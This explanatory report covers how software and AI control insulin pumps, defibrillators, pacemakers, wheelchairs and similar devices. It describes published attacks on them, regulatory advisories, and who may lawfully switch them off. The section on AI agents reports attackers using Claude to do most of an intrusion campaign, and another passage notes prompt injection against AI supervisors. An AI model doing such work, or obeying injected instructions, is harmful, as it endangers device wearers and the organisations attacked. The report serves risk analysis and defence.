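# AI control of devices that constrain people: override, safe disabling and assurance

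## How software controls devices that hold, dose, move or lock a person

A constraining device is hardware on, in or around a person that limits or acts on the body. Examples include insulin pumps, pacemakers, powered exoskeletons, ignition interlocks, ankle monitors, and industrial robots when people work within their reach. Most run on software that sends commands to an actuator, which is the pump, electrode, motor, brake or lock that does the physical work. Safety depends on who or what can change a command and on what happens to the person when the device stops.

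### From sensor to body

The automated insulin pump is a good example of the route a command takes, because the whole route repeats every few minutes. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that helps cells take up glucose from the blood. They have to take insulin in doses that stay within a narrow range, because too little leaves blood glucose high and too much drives it dangerously low. *What is the pancreas?*, a primer from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), divides the automated system into four parts: a glucose monitor, a control algorithm, a pump and the patient.

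The monitor's sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid around the cells. A transmitter sends the readings to the system, which calculates the glucose level, its direction and its rate of change. Glucose levels in this fluid lag behind those in the blood, so after a meal or during exercise the software works from slightly outdated information. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes this lag as one of the main obstacles to full automation.

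The controller is the software that turns readings into a dose. One long-established type, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, adds up three terms:

dose rate = K₁ × (current error) + K₂ × (accumulated past error) + K₃ × (rate of change of the error)

The error is the gap between measured and target glucose, and the three constants set how strongly the controller reacts to each term. A PID controller responds only after glucose has moved away from the target. Model predictive control, the main alternative, uses a mathematical model of the person's glucose to forecast the effect of possible doses and picks the one that keeps the forecast closest to target. In a randomized crossover trial that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite, people spent 74.4% of the time in the target range with a personalized predictive controller and 63.7% with PID, with no significant difference in time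 below 70 mg/dL. The advantage lasts only while the model fits the person, whose insulin sensitivity and daily habits change over time.

Commercial systems commonly adjust the insulin dose every five minutes and forecast glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. The controller's location varies. In the Omnipod 5, the algorithm runs inside the pod on the wearer's skin and the sensor sends readings directly to the pod, according to T1D Exchange's *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems Technology*. CamAPS FX runs the algorithm in a phone app. In the trial behind *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, the app received sensor readings over Bluetooth and sent the pump a new rate every 8 to 12 minutes. Leaving the phone at home therefore interrupts automated control in CamAPS FX but not in the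 Omnipod 5.

The pump then pushes rapid-acting insulin under the skin. The insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. Nobody can remove it, so a wrong command keeps acting on the body after the pump has stopped. The sensor later detects the change in glucose, and the next calculation adjusts the delivery. This continual adjustment based on sensor readings is called closed-loop control. Most systems are still hybrids because the wearer has to announce meals.

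### Other places where a command can enter

The wearer's phone app is the most obvious way for software to control a device. An Omnipod 5 user can use a phone to start and stop automated mode, give an extra dose (a bolus) and change settings. The phone matters even more for the MiniMed Flex, a pump with no screen. Patient Care Online (2026) reported in March that FDA had cleared the pump for smartphone control.

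Clinicians set an insulin pump's background insulin rate, ratio of insulin to carbohydrate and correction factor, and revise them periodically. *Real‐World Experience With Control‐IQ Technology in Saudi Children With Insulin‐Dependent Diabetes* describes one hospital's routine of weekly calls and remote data reviews in the first two to four weeks, then a review every one to three months. For a pacemaker, the clinician uses a dedicated programmer, a console that communicates with the implant by radio. Other settings are fixed. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* notes that Tandem's Control-IQ assumes insulin acts for five hours, and neither patient nor doctor can change that value.

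A manufacturer's server can also control a device if it sends settings or software back to it. The Saudi families uploaded glucose data to a server, but a clinician read the data and decided what to change. A server that only collects data cannot dose anyone. Ankle monitors commonly depend on a server that sends settings to the device, because the supervising agency enters curfews and permitted zones at its own end.

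A software update changes a device most, because it replaces the rule by which the device computes every later command. *FDA clears Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm enhancements* (Law, 2025) reports that Insulet received clearance for a new dosing algorithm with glucose targets from 100 to 150 mg/dL. In early 2023, the lowest available target was 110 mg/dL. A mistaken update affects every wearer who installs it, whereas a mistaken bolus affects one person once and a mistaken setting affects one person until somebody notices.

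### Three families of device

Insulin pumps, pacemakers, nerve stimulators, ventilators and the anesthesia machines that adjust a drug to a patient's brain signals all deliver energy or drugs. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) traces harm from such automatic devices to delivering too much or too little, over a short time or over the whole period of use. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures and death. A pump that stops does harm more slowly. Because pumps carry only rapid-acting insulin, the body runs short within hours, glucose rises, and the patient can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A ventilator that stops can harm a patient within minutes.

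Other devices hold or move the body. An exoskeleton has motors strapped to the wearer's legs or trunk, and if it acts wrongly, it can force a joint past its range or throw the wearer off balance. An industrial robot that shares a workspace with people can strike or clamp them. Stopping the device does not always make the person safe. A powered knee that goes limp in mid-step lets the wearer fall, and one that locks may topple them. A robot arm that halts while pressing a worker against a wall keeps the worker pinned.

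The remaining group of devices restricts people through an order or a lock. An ignition interlock keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. An ankle monitor reports where the wearer is but doesn't physically hold them, so the restriction comes from a court order and the people who enforce it. Malfunctions in these devices often cause harm indirectly. A false location can bring the police to the wearer's door, and an interlock that passes a drunk driver endangers other people on the road. Designers decide in advance what happens when such a device stops working. A lock that loses power either opens or stays shut, and one that stays shut can trap someone in a fire.

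### Hazard, harm and risk

Engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard that FDA recommends to device makers, defines harm as injury or damage, especially to people's health. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

A full insulin reservoir attached to a sleeping person is a hazard all night, even if nothing goes wrong. The harm it could cause is a seizure from low glucose. The risk depends on how often the sensor reads falsely high for long enough to matter, and on how much insulin the pump would deliver in that time. A better sensor lowers the probability of harm and a cap on the hourly dose lowers its severity, but neither removes the hazard.

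FDA sorts the causes of hazards into patient, device and use. A patient's response to therapy may vary from day to day or change with another drug, so therapy can go wrong even when every component works. For the device, FDA lists noisy or inaccurate sensors, lost communication, delays, and an actuator that delivers a different amount from the one the algorithm set. Use-related causes involve the people in charge, who after months of watching a reliable machine may check it less (complacency), trust it without verifying (automation bias), lose track of the patient's state or forget how to do the job by hand. These problems matter most when the automation stops and a person has to take over.

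### Malfunction and attack

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when needed. If an insulin pump is supposed to suspend insulin when glucose is falling, functional safety concerns whether it does so despite a worn sensor, a software bug or a weak battery. Security concerns whether an attacker can send the pump a command, block one, or alter the readings the controller relies on.

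CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also uses "safety" only for functional safety and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with eight partner agencies for the operators of factories, dams and other plants where computers control physical processes.

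Accidental failures and deliberate attacks call for different reasoning. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks and design for that rate. They have no such rate for an attacker, who can wait for the worst moment or cause two failures at once that would almost never coincide by chance. Either can give a patient the same overdose, which is why FDA lists cybersecurity threats among device-related hazards. The remedies can also conflict, since a password that keeps out a stranger may also keep out an emergency doctor.

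### Four roles for AI

"AI control" of a constraining device can mean four different arrangements, which differ in how directly the AI's output reaches the body.

AI can be the controller inside the device. Most commercial insulin systems use control methods that engineers wrote by hand, but researchers have also run human tests of learned controllers, which get their behavior from training on data. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews two from the University of Virginia (UVA). For one of them, the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, researchers trained a neural network on about 4.5 million simulated days of an existing predictive controller to reproduce that controller's doses. Adults then used each controller for one 20-hour session in a hotel. Their glucose was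 in the target range 86.08% of the time with the network and 87.25% with the original. Given identical inputs, the two controllers' doses differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin per hour. The network needed about a sixth of the computing time.

The other system, AIDANET, also replaces a predictive controller with a small network. Six adults used it for a week of ordinary life and, when they announced no meals, spent 67.7% of the time in range. The trial was too small to reveal much about rare dangers. Even if no serious events occurred in those 42 person-days, the result would be statistically compatible with one every 14 person-days (with no events in n days, the 95% upper bound on the daily rate is roughly 3/n). UVA Health's *Fully Closed Loop Study for Adults ages 18 and up* advertises a four-month home trial. Both networks imitate a controller that people designed and understood,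 so their results show that a network can copy such a controller faithfully, not that it can work out safe dosing for itself.

Rodrigues and colleagues also describe a system in which a neural network predicts low glucose and suspends insulin delivery. The trial found no adverse events over 76 hours, but both systems it compared included this network, so the trial cannot show how much the network contributed.

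AI can act as a supervisor that adjusts the settings within which a simpler controller works, and products that do this are already on the market. The Jerusalem Post's *DreaMed wins FDA clearance for AI insulin recommendation technology* reported that DreaMed's Advisor Pro analyzes glucose and pump data in the cloud and sends the clinician recommended pump settings. FDA (2023) cleared the company's endo.digital platform as an "Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device". In a more recent example that also involves the patient, UVA researchers built each user a digital twin, a virtual model of that person's glucose and habits for testing changes before making them. UVA School of Medicine's *Center for Diabetes Technology Researchers Highlight Human-Machine Collaboration for Diabetes Management* reports that their six-month trial had 72 participants, and its *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes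 Management Isn't Automation* (2026) reports that time in range rose from 72% to 77%. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* describes what appears to be the same trial and adds that the researchers re-optimized the therapy settings every two weeks.

It is hard to judge how much protection comes from having a person approve each recommendation. In a hospital trial in the review by Rodrigues and colleagues, physicians adopted 98.9% of an AI system's insulin recommendations, and glucose control was no worse than under senior endocrinologists. The high adoption rate could reflect excellent advice or light checking. Patients at home were more selective. They accepted 78.7% of the meal doses that an adaptive calculator suggested, compared with 93.5% from an ordinary one, and their time in the target glucose range did not improve.

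A software agent would operate the device from outside, through the app or screen made for a human user. CISA and its partners define AI agents as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions on its own. Such an agent could in principle use the app for a phone-controlled pump, and the pump might have no way to distinguish the agent's taps from the wearer's. The review found no documented example of an agent operating a constraining device this way, which is weak evidence that nobody has tried it. The nearest case is a voice program on Amazon's Alexa. Patients with type 2 diabetes reported their fasting glucose, and the program calculated their next insulin dose from rules that clinicians had approved and read it out. The patients injected the insulin themselves. For industrial plants, CISA and its partners place language models and agents mainly in business networks, well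 away from the controllers. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and judge that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

Finally, someone with no authority over a device can use AI to look for a flaw in its software or write code to exploit one. This use, too, lacks a documented case against a constraining device. The agencies do warn that an attacker can manipulate an AI system that the operator has installed, for instance through prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material the AI reads. Adding an AI supervisor to a device therefore gives attackers another target.

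## How commands to these devices are overridden or taken over

An override is a command that takes precedence over what the device would otherwise do, whether or not the sender has the right to give it. A woman overrides her insulin pump when she tells it to suspend delivery before a run. A stranger who sends the same command by radio also overrides it, because the pump responds the same way to both.

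In ordinary speech, "override" also covers four other kinds of interference, which act on different layers of the control chain and need different defenses. The table gives an example of each of the five for an insulin pump.

| Kind of interference | Layer it acts on | Example in an insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The command to the actuator, or the setting behind it | Someone orders an extra dose |
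| Bypassing a protection | The check between the command and the actuator | Someone lifts the cap on the size of a dose |
| Inhibiting a function | The controller, which stops one task and carries on with the rest | Someone turns off the automatic suspension for low glucose |
| Denying service | The power, radio link or computing time that every function needs | Someone drains the battery or blocks the sensor's signal |
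| Replacing the software | The program that computes the commands | Someone installs a different dosing algorithm |

Most of these methods also have legitimate uses. Clinicians turn off functions that a patient doesn't need, and manufacturers replace software with every update. One message can fit two rows, since an order to turn off a function is a command whose effect is inhibition. Such messages are better classified by their lasting effect. New software can do everything else in the table and also display false information about it. Falsifying the sensor readings fits none of the rows, because the commands are unchanged and the controller works as designed, but with false data.

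The access an attacker needs matters as much as the kind of interference. Some attacks require touching the device, some require a radio within centimeters or within Bluetooth range, and others work over a hospital network or the internet. The distance required limits who could try an attack and how many people one attacker could reach at once. The outage at the ignition interlock company Intoxalock showed that denial of service can begin far from the device.

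### The 2008 defibrillator study

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin below the collarbone and monitors the heartbeat. It paces a slow heart with small electrical pulses and can end a dangerous rhythm with a large shock. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) examined a Medtronic model sold in the US since 2003. They knew of no earlier rigorous public study of how a commercial implant behaved under attack.

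The researchers needed a radio transmitter within several centimeters of the implant, but no password. They didn't try to extend the range. They also noted that the clinicians' programmer had no technical safeguard to restrict it to authorized staff.

With this access they read the made-up patient information stored on the implant and changed the name and the clock. They also turned off every therapy they had previously enabled, which is listed as inhibition in the table. An ICD in that state would not respond to a dangerous heart rhythm.

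Researchers overrode an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) by commanding it to deliver a shock of about one joule. Doctors use this shock to provoke ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm the ICD exists to stop. This tests whether the device works, and cardiologists stand by in case it fails. The researchers fired the shock into an electrical resistor instead of a heart. At least three of 30 attempts succeeded, with an average peak of 137.7 volts, compared with 138.4 volts when they used the manufacturer's programmer. They could still trigger the shock after turning off the therapies that would have treated the fibrillation.

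The same experiment showed that a safeguard the manufacturer had put in the programmer's software could be bypassed by using a different transmitter. The software made it hard for a doctor to order the test shock by accident while therapies were off, but the implant made no such check. Halperin and colleagues argued that the implant itself should confirm that therapies are on before it accepts the test command. Similarly, a dose limit in an insulin pump's phone app restricts only people who use the app.

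These were bench tests of a single model, and no patient or animal took part. The researchers tried the attacks only on an implant they had already been studying, so the results don't show that a stranger could do the same to an unfamiliar one. The attacks were also limited to short range, though that limit may have been temporary. Newer ICDs already had a second, longer-range radio, which lets a bedside monitor collect data while the patient sleeps. A timeline in *The IoT Within Us*, a blog post from the software security company Black Duck, lists a December 2016 study that found long-distance radio attacks on an implantable defibrillator possible.

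### Draining the battery

An attacker who cannot send an implant a valid command may still be able to drain its battery. Halperin and colleagues found evidence that an outsider could keep the ICD communicating indefinitely. They suggested that this would shorten the battery's life but did not measure how much power the communication used.

Simple arithmetic shows what it would take. Suppose the extra communication raises the drain on the battery to k times its normal level, and the attacker can keep this up for a fraction f of the time. A battery that would have lasted L years then lasts

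L / (1 + f × (k − 1)) years.

If an attack drained a seven-year battery ten times faster than normal for one hour a day, the battery would last about 5.1 years. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that the attack has to be repeated over a long period to have much effect. Few people could hold a transmitter within centimeters of someone's chest for an hour every day without the person noticing, but a longer-range radio makes repeated attacks much easier.

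An attacker can drain an implant's battery even if the implant requires a password, because it spends energy receiving each request and checking the sender's credentials, including for requests it rejects. Halperin and colleagues therefore built a prototype that powers the check with energy from the requester's radio signal. They never installed it in a real implant.

The consequences of a drained battery depend on how easily someone can restore power. The wearer of an insulin pump can usually change or recharge the battery. An ICD has a sealed, non-rechargeable battery, so if it drains early, the patient needs surgery sooner to replace the device. A patient who misses the low-battery warning loses the therapy when the battery runs out.

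### Warnings about pumps and pacemakers

Manufacturers and regulators later warned about products that patients were already using. According to Black Duck's timeline, Johnson & Johnson told more than 100,000 patients in October 2016 that an attacker could make their insulin pumps deliver an overdose.

A second pump warning, FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), came in June 2019 and covered the MiniMed 508 and several Paradigm models. Someone nearby could connect wirelessly and change the settings so that the pump delivered too much insulin or stopped. FDA knew of no patient harmed this way. Medtronic could not fix the problem with an update, so it recalled the pumps and offered replacements. AHA (2019), the American Hospital Association's news service, reported that about 4,000 US patients were using them.

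FDA asked patients waiting for a new pump to keep the old one within their control, keep its serial number private, watch their glucose closely and cancel any dose they hadn't ordered. This advice relied mainly on the wearer to detect an attack, which is a weak safeguard during sleep. In a later alert about the MiniMed 600 series, which AHA also reported, FDA again warned that unauthorized access could lead to too much or too little insulin. It knew of no reports of that happening either.

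Replacing a pacemaker takes surgery, which makes it harder to decide what to do about a flaw in one. FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) covered 465,000 pacemakers in the United States made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had since acquired. SC Media cited a BBC figure of 745,000 worldwide. Firmware is the software embedded in a device's hardware. Someone with commercially available equipment could access a pacemaker and change its programming. FDA named rapid battery depletion and inappropriate pacing as possible harms, but had no reports of harm to patients.

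Abbott addressed the problem with new firmware that requires any external device to provide authorization before it can communicate with the pacemaker. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute.

The update itself carried risks. The FDA published malfunction rates from the company's earlier firmware updates, and the right-hand column below applies those rates to all 465,000 US devices.

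| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected cases if every US device had the update |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Loss of programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

The update would have made about 14 pacemakers stop working altogether, to prevent a kind of attack that nobody had yet seen. This comparison makes the update look worse than it was, because those pacemakers would have failed in a clinic, where people could help, while an attack could happen anywhere. FDA also advised doctors to consider updating the pacemakers of patients who depend on pacing where temporary pacing was available. But nobody could estimate the probability of an attack, so neither FDA nor the patients' doctors could calculate a net benefit. FDA left the decision to each patient and doctor, and together with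 Abbott it recommended against removing pacemakers as a precaution.

In April 2018, Abbott extended its cybersecurity patch to 11 families of implantable defibrillators (Mulero, 2018).

### Advisories from 2025 and 2026

The most serious recent case involves powered wheelchairs, which can throw out the person they carry. CISA's *WHILL Model C2 Electric Wheelchairs and Model F Power Chairs* (2025), published on December 30, warned that the chairs accepted Bluetooth connections without checking who was connecting. Anyone in range could override the user's control by steering the chair, bypass its speed restrictions and change its configuration.

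Researchers at the security firm QED Secure Solutions found the flaw during a company hackathon. They drove a WHILL wheelchair with a keyboard and a game controller, faster than its intended limit for remote control. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Expose WHILL Wheelchair Safety Risks via Remote Hacking* describes a video in which they send a chair down a flight of stairs at high speed. QED's co-founder, Billy Rios, said an attacker might be able to keep control after the chair left the original Bluetooth range, but his team had not demonstrated this.

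WHILL repaired the chair in several stages over six months. According to CISA, WHILL deployed its first fixes on December 29. One moved protection of the speed settings into the chair's firmware, so that the phone app could no longer change them without authorization. Halperin and colleagues had recommended the same remedy for implants, with the check built into the device. Another fix blocked unlock commands while the chair was moving. None of the listed fixes required authentication for Bluetooth connections, and Rios told SecurityWeek that his team had not received the update and could not test it.

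In March WHILL went further and offered firmware that turned Bluetooth off entirely. Users lost remote control and the app connection but could still drive normally. The company's *Voluntary Safety Notice* (2026) acknowledged that unauthorized control near stairs, a cliff or a public road could cause serious injury or death.

WHILL's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) announced on June 29 that FDA had cleared firmware with encrypted Bluetooth. On July 31, WHILL's *Notice* (2026) announced a further update that the company said strengthened the encryption. Owners have to install the fix through the app, and a chair without the fix remains vulnerable. Owners who don't use the app must first download it and connect it to the chair.

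Two sets of flaws in Medtronic's remote monitoring of heart implants were less dangerous. One affected the MyCareLink home monitor, which sends data from a patient's implant to the clinic. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* (2025) warned that an attacker could access sensitive data and manipulate how the monitor worked. Medtronic (2025) said the attacker would have to physically tamper with the monitor and could not directly harm the patient. The company began sending out automatic updates in June 2025 and had released the last of them by May 7, 2026. The other set affected the CareLink Network, the web service where clinicians view the data. Medtronic said an attacker could work out valid passwords and see user information. It fixed those flaws in December 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Medtronic's claim that an attacker could not directly harm the patient is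 reasonable for equipment that only reports data, but a monitor that fails to report could still delay treatment.

CISA's *Fourth Frontier Frontier X Mobile Application, Frontier X2* (May 28, 2026) describes the most recent of these device flaws, which affects a wearable heart monitor. Someone in Bluetooth range could start or stop the monitor's recording, disable it, or imitate it and send false heart and breathing rates to the user's app. The flaw shows how false readings could reach software that makes decisions about a patient, although the monitor is not itself a constraining device because it does not act on the body. At the time of publication, the manufacturer was still working on a complete fix. It advised users to connect the monitor to their own app before starting an activity, because the monitor accepts only one app at a time.

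CISA rated the wheelchair flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and the heart monitor flaw 8.8, but these scores are a poor measure of the danger to a person. They come from a standard formula that rates damage by the effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the product and its data. Both flaws received the same marks for damage, even though one could send a wheelchair down a staircase and the other could make a monitor show the wrong heart rate. The scores differ only because CISA treated the wheelchair as reachable over a network, although its own advisory describes an attacker within Bluetooth range.

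### Whether an attack has injured a patient

There is no publicly confirmed case of a deliberate attack injuring someone through a worn or implanted device. Halperin and colleagues knew of none in 2008. The FDA reported none in its 2017 pacemaker notice or its 2019 pump notice. WHILL had received no reports of exploitation or injury by March 2026, and CISA knew of no public exploitation of the wheelchair or heart monitor flaws when it published its advisories.

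Malware has infected medical equipment. According to Black Duck's timeline, the US Department of Veterans Affairs counted 181 infected devices between 2009 and June 2016. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which spread indiscriminately between computers, infected an injector used for medical imaging in a US hospital. These incidents do not show that anyone used malware to change a patient's treatment.

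The lack of confirmed injuries is good evidence that such attacks are uncommon, but weaker evidence that none has occurred. An insulin overdose caused by an attacker looks much like one caused by a faulty sensor or a mistaken entry, so a doctor treating it has little reason to suspect a crime. The device's records may not help either. In the 2008 experiments, the ICD logged the date and time of the forced shock, but the researchers could also reset the clock that supplied those times. An attacker needs to get close to each victim, which makes these attacks a poor way to extort money from large numbers of people. This may explain the lack of confirmed cases better than the devices' security does.

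### Triton

In the best-known deliberate attack on a safety function, intruders tampered with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. A safety controller is a separate computer that shuts the process down when, for example, pressure or temperature leaves safe limits. The security company FireEye disclosed the attack that December and named the malware Triton.

The intruders had remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and they used it to load their own code. Triton thus replaced software in the layer meant to catch failures elsewhere in the plant. Some of the controllers detected a fault in their code and entered their safe state, which stopped the plant and prompted the owner to investigate. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability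 to do physical damage. In 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

Triton is relevant to constraining devices because many of them also rely on a simple protective layer to limit what a more complex controller can do, such as an hourly dose cap in a pump. This layer offers little protection against an attacker who can change it by the same route as the controller. Unlike many patients' devices, the plant could also be stopped safely. A pacemaker that switched itself off on detecting altered code could kill the patient.

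### AI agents

AI agents have already broken into the computer systems of real organizations. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that attackers had used Claude against about thirty organizations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believed the Chinese state backed the group, and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attackers were after data, so the campaign is evidence about business networks and accounts, and only indirectly about equipment that runs machinery. That indirect evidence still matters because Triton's intruders also worked through an ordinary computer before they reached the safety controllers.

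No published case involves an AI agent taking over a device on a person's body, and none of the 2025 and 2026 device advisories described here names an agent as the attacker. Bluetooth's short range gives some protection, because software on a distant server cannot connect directly to a wheelchair or a pump. But the user's phone is usually in range, and encryption between the phone and the device might not stop an agent that had gained control of the phone.

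## Who may override a device, and how emergency access works

Being able to override a device doesn't give anyone the right to do so, and some people who have the right can't use it without help. A dying patient, for example, may have the right to stop her defibrillator but be unable to turn it off permanently herself, because that takes a clinician's programming device.

### Who can claim authority

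Authority is a recognized right to give a command, and several people can claim it over the same device. For medical devices, the wearer's claim comes first. According to the *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* (Lampert, Hayes and colleagues, 2010), US law and medical ethics allow a patient who can make decisions to refuse any treatment or have it withdrawn, including a pacemaker or defibrillator, even if she is not terminally ill and will die without it.

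That ability is called decision-making capacity. The patient has to understand the relevant information, appreciate her situation, reason about it, communicate a choice, and choose in line with her own values. Clinicians should ask for more proof of capacity when the consequences are more serious, but they shouldn't treat disagreement with their advice as a sign that she lacks it. The law presumes that adults are competent until a court declares otherwise. If a patient has lost capacity, a surrogate has the same right to refuse on her behalf. The surrogate is the person she named in advance or, if she named no one, usually the relative state law ranks first.

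A clinician's authority comes mostly from the patient's consent. According to Lampert and colleagues, a clinician who continues a treatment after the patient has refused it commits battery, whatever the intention. In an emergency, however, a clinician may treat someone who cannot consent. A clinician who objects to turning off a device may decline but must involve a colleague who will do it.

Other parties have narrower claims to override a device. A bystander who interferes with someone else's device can appeal only to necessity, the principle that excuses a normally forbidden act when it prevents a greater harm. A court can rule on a patient's competence or settle a dispute over treatment. The wearer's consent cannot lift a court-ordered restriction, such as an ankle monitor. Manufacturers are responsible for the safety of their products, which gives them grounds to recall or update a device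 but no say in whether a particular patient keeps using it. They have more influence in practice, because they make the programmers used to adjust devices and their employees sometimes take part in deactivations.

An AI system may override a device only with authority delegated by a person or institution, and nobody can delegate more authority than they hold. For example, a wearer could let an assistant suspend her insulin pump but not cancel her curfew.

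Engineers express authority over a device as a list of permissions, which may not match people's legal rights to control it. Siddiqi, Doerr and Strydis (2020) propose *IMDfence*, a security protocol for medical implants, and suggest that patients, relatives and nurses might only read the implant's status. Physicians and paramedics could also change its settings or suspend it, and technicians could replace its firmware. The patient would then have some of the weakest access, despite having the strongest right to stop the implant. This would protect her from mistakes and from anyone who steals her implant reader, but she would need somebody else to stop the implant for her.

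### Turning off a defibrillator near the end of life

A defibrillator can make dying worse. As the heart fails, the device may detect one dangerous rhythm after another and shock a conscious patient each time. Lampert and colleagues report that 20% of defibrillator patients receive shocks in their last weeks, and quote a relative of a man whose device fired 12 times in one night. Turning off the shocks does not stop the heart, but a later lethal rhythm would go untreated.

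Lampert and colleagues distinguish turning off a pacemaker or defibrillator from assisted suicide and euthanasia because the clinician intends to remove a treatment that the patient finds burdensome, and the patient dies of the underlying disease. The US Supreme Court has made the same distinction for life-sustaining treatment in general, although it had not ruled on these devices specifically. The Heart Rhythm Society published their statement in 2010, reaffirmed it in March 2023 and plans to assess it again in 2028.

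Deactivation is not routine, despite agreement on the principle. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study in which 42% of defibrillator patients who died had had the device deactivated, and 9% received shocks in their last month. Only 35% had discussed deactivation, so some devices were apparently turned off without a recorded conversation with the patient. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* (Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) reports a lower rate at one Tokyo hospital, where 12 of 51 patients who died of worsening heart failure had the therapy deactivated.

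### Whether stopping a pacemaker is different

Doctors disagree more about turning off pacemakers, especially when the patient's heart depends on pacing. One common test lowers the pacing rate to 30 beats per minute for at least ten seconds. If the heart produces no rhythm of its own at that rate or faster, the patient is dependent. *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* (Portig, Hofacker and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that found dependence in 131 of 802 pacemaker patients, or 16%. When pacing stops in such a patient, a slow substitute rhythm normally takes over. If it comes too late, the patient can die or suffer brain damage.

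Some doctors think it matters morally how soon death follows when a device is turned off. *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* defends turning off a defibrillator partly because death does not occur at once, and distinguishes this from turning off a pacemaker. Other proposed differences are that pacing is continuous, that it may have gone on for decades, and that the pacemaker has become part of the body. A more philosophical distinction is between treatments that help the body restore its own balance and treatments that take over a function it has lost.

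Lampert and colleagues answer most of these points by comparison. Ventilators also work continuously, and dialysis can go on for years, yet doctors widely accept that a patient may stop either. Lampert and colleagues don't think it matters ethically or legally whether a device is inside the body. The same comparison counts against the philosophical version, because a ventilator also takes over a lost function. Anyone who thinks a quick death rules out stopping a pacemaker has to explain why it doesn't rule out stopping a ventilator.

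The test of intent is harder to apply to pacemakers. A defibrillator's shocks are an obvious burden, and a patient can want them to end without wanting to die. Pacing usually causes no sensation, so a healthy person who asks to stop it may have no aim except death. *Comprehensive care for people living with heart failure* argues that doctors should never question keeping pacing on, because patients don't notice it and it prevents symptoms. That is a good reason for a doctor not to suggest stopping, but a weaker one for refusing a patient who understands the likely symptoms and still wants it stopped.

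Portig and colleagues found that German cardiologists' willingness depended heavily on how long the patient had left to live. They sent questionnaires to all 288 cardiology departments in the country and received 247 replies from 137 of them. Each respondent considered three dependent patients who had made an informed request and had an advance directive and their family's support.

| Patient | Cardiologists who would stop pacing |
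|---|---|
| Aged 85, with hours or a few days to live | 61% |
| Aged 60, with pancreatic cancer and about three months to live | 28% |
| Aged 75, with no serious illness apart from the heart condition | 14% |

By the American statement's reasoning, all three patients have the same right. Of the same cardiologists, 84% had agreed in general that it was possible and correct to fulfill a patient's wish to stop pacing. Among those who refused the healthy 75-year-old, 69% said they would feel responsible for his immediate death and 47% feared legal consequences. The cases were hypothetical, fewer than half of the departments answered, and German law on the matter is unsettled, so the survey is better evidence of these doctors' unease than of what they would do with a real patient.

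European guidance does little to settle the question. The *EHRA Expert Consensus Statement on the management of cardiovascular implantable electronic devices* focuses on defibrillators in patients with irreversible or terminal illness. Portig and colleagues found that the 2021 European pacing guidelines contain only one sentence on the right to refuse pacing.

### Letting in the ambulance crew

End-of-life decisions usually leave time to find the right clinician and programming device, but an emergency may not. A crew treating an unconscious stranger may need to stop or reprogram an implant within minutes, and access controls that block an attacker can also block the crew. Denning, Fu and Kohno observed in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (2008) that a doctor and an attacker could use the same commercial programming device, and the implant would have little or no way to tell them apart.

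Even without a lock, an emergency crew may be unable to access an implant. Siddiqi and colleagues point out that the crew seldom knows the implant's make in advance and that an ambulance cannot carry every manufacturer's reader. They concluded in 2020 that commercial implants did not offer true emergency access.

Holding a magnet over most cardiac implants turns off some therapy or switches the implant to a default behavior, such as pacing at a fixed rate. This requires no password, network or knowledge of the manufacturer, so anyone can do it. Siddiqi and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a strong magnet on public transport. The harm is limited because a magnet cannot set an arbitrary new program.

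Short-range radio access allows much more, but requiring short range is weak protection against attackers. Denning and colleagues note that attackers have often extended the range of supposedly short-range equipment. Attackers could also hide a transmitter where people have to pass close to it, such as at a subway turnstile.

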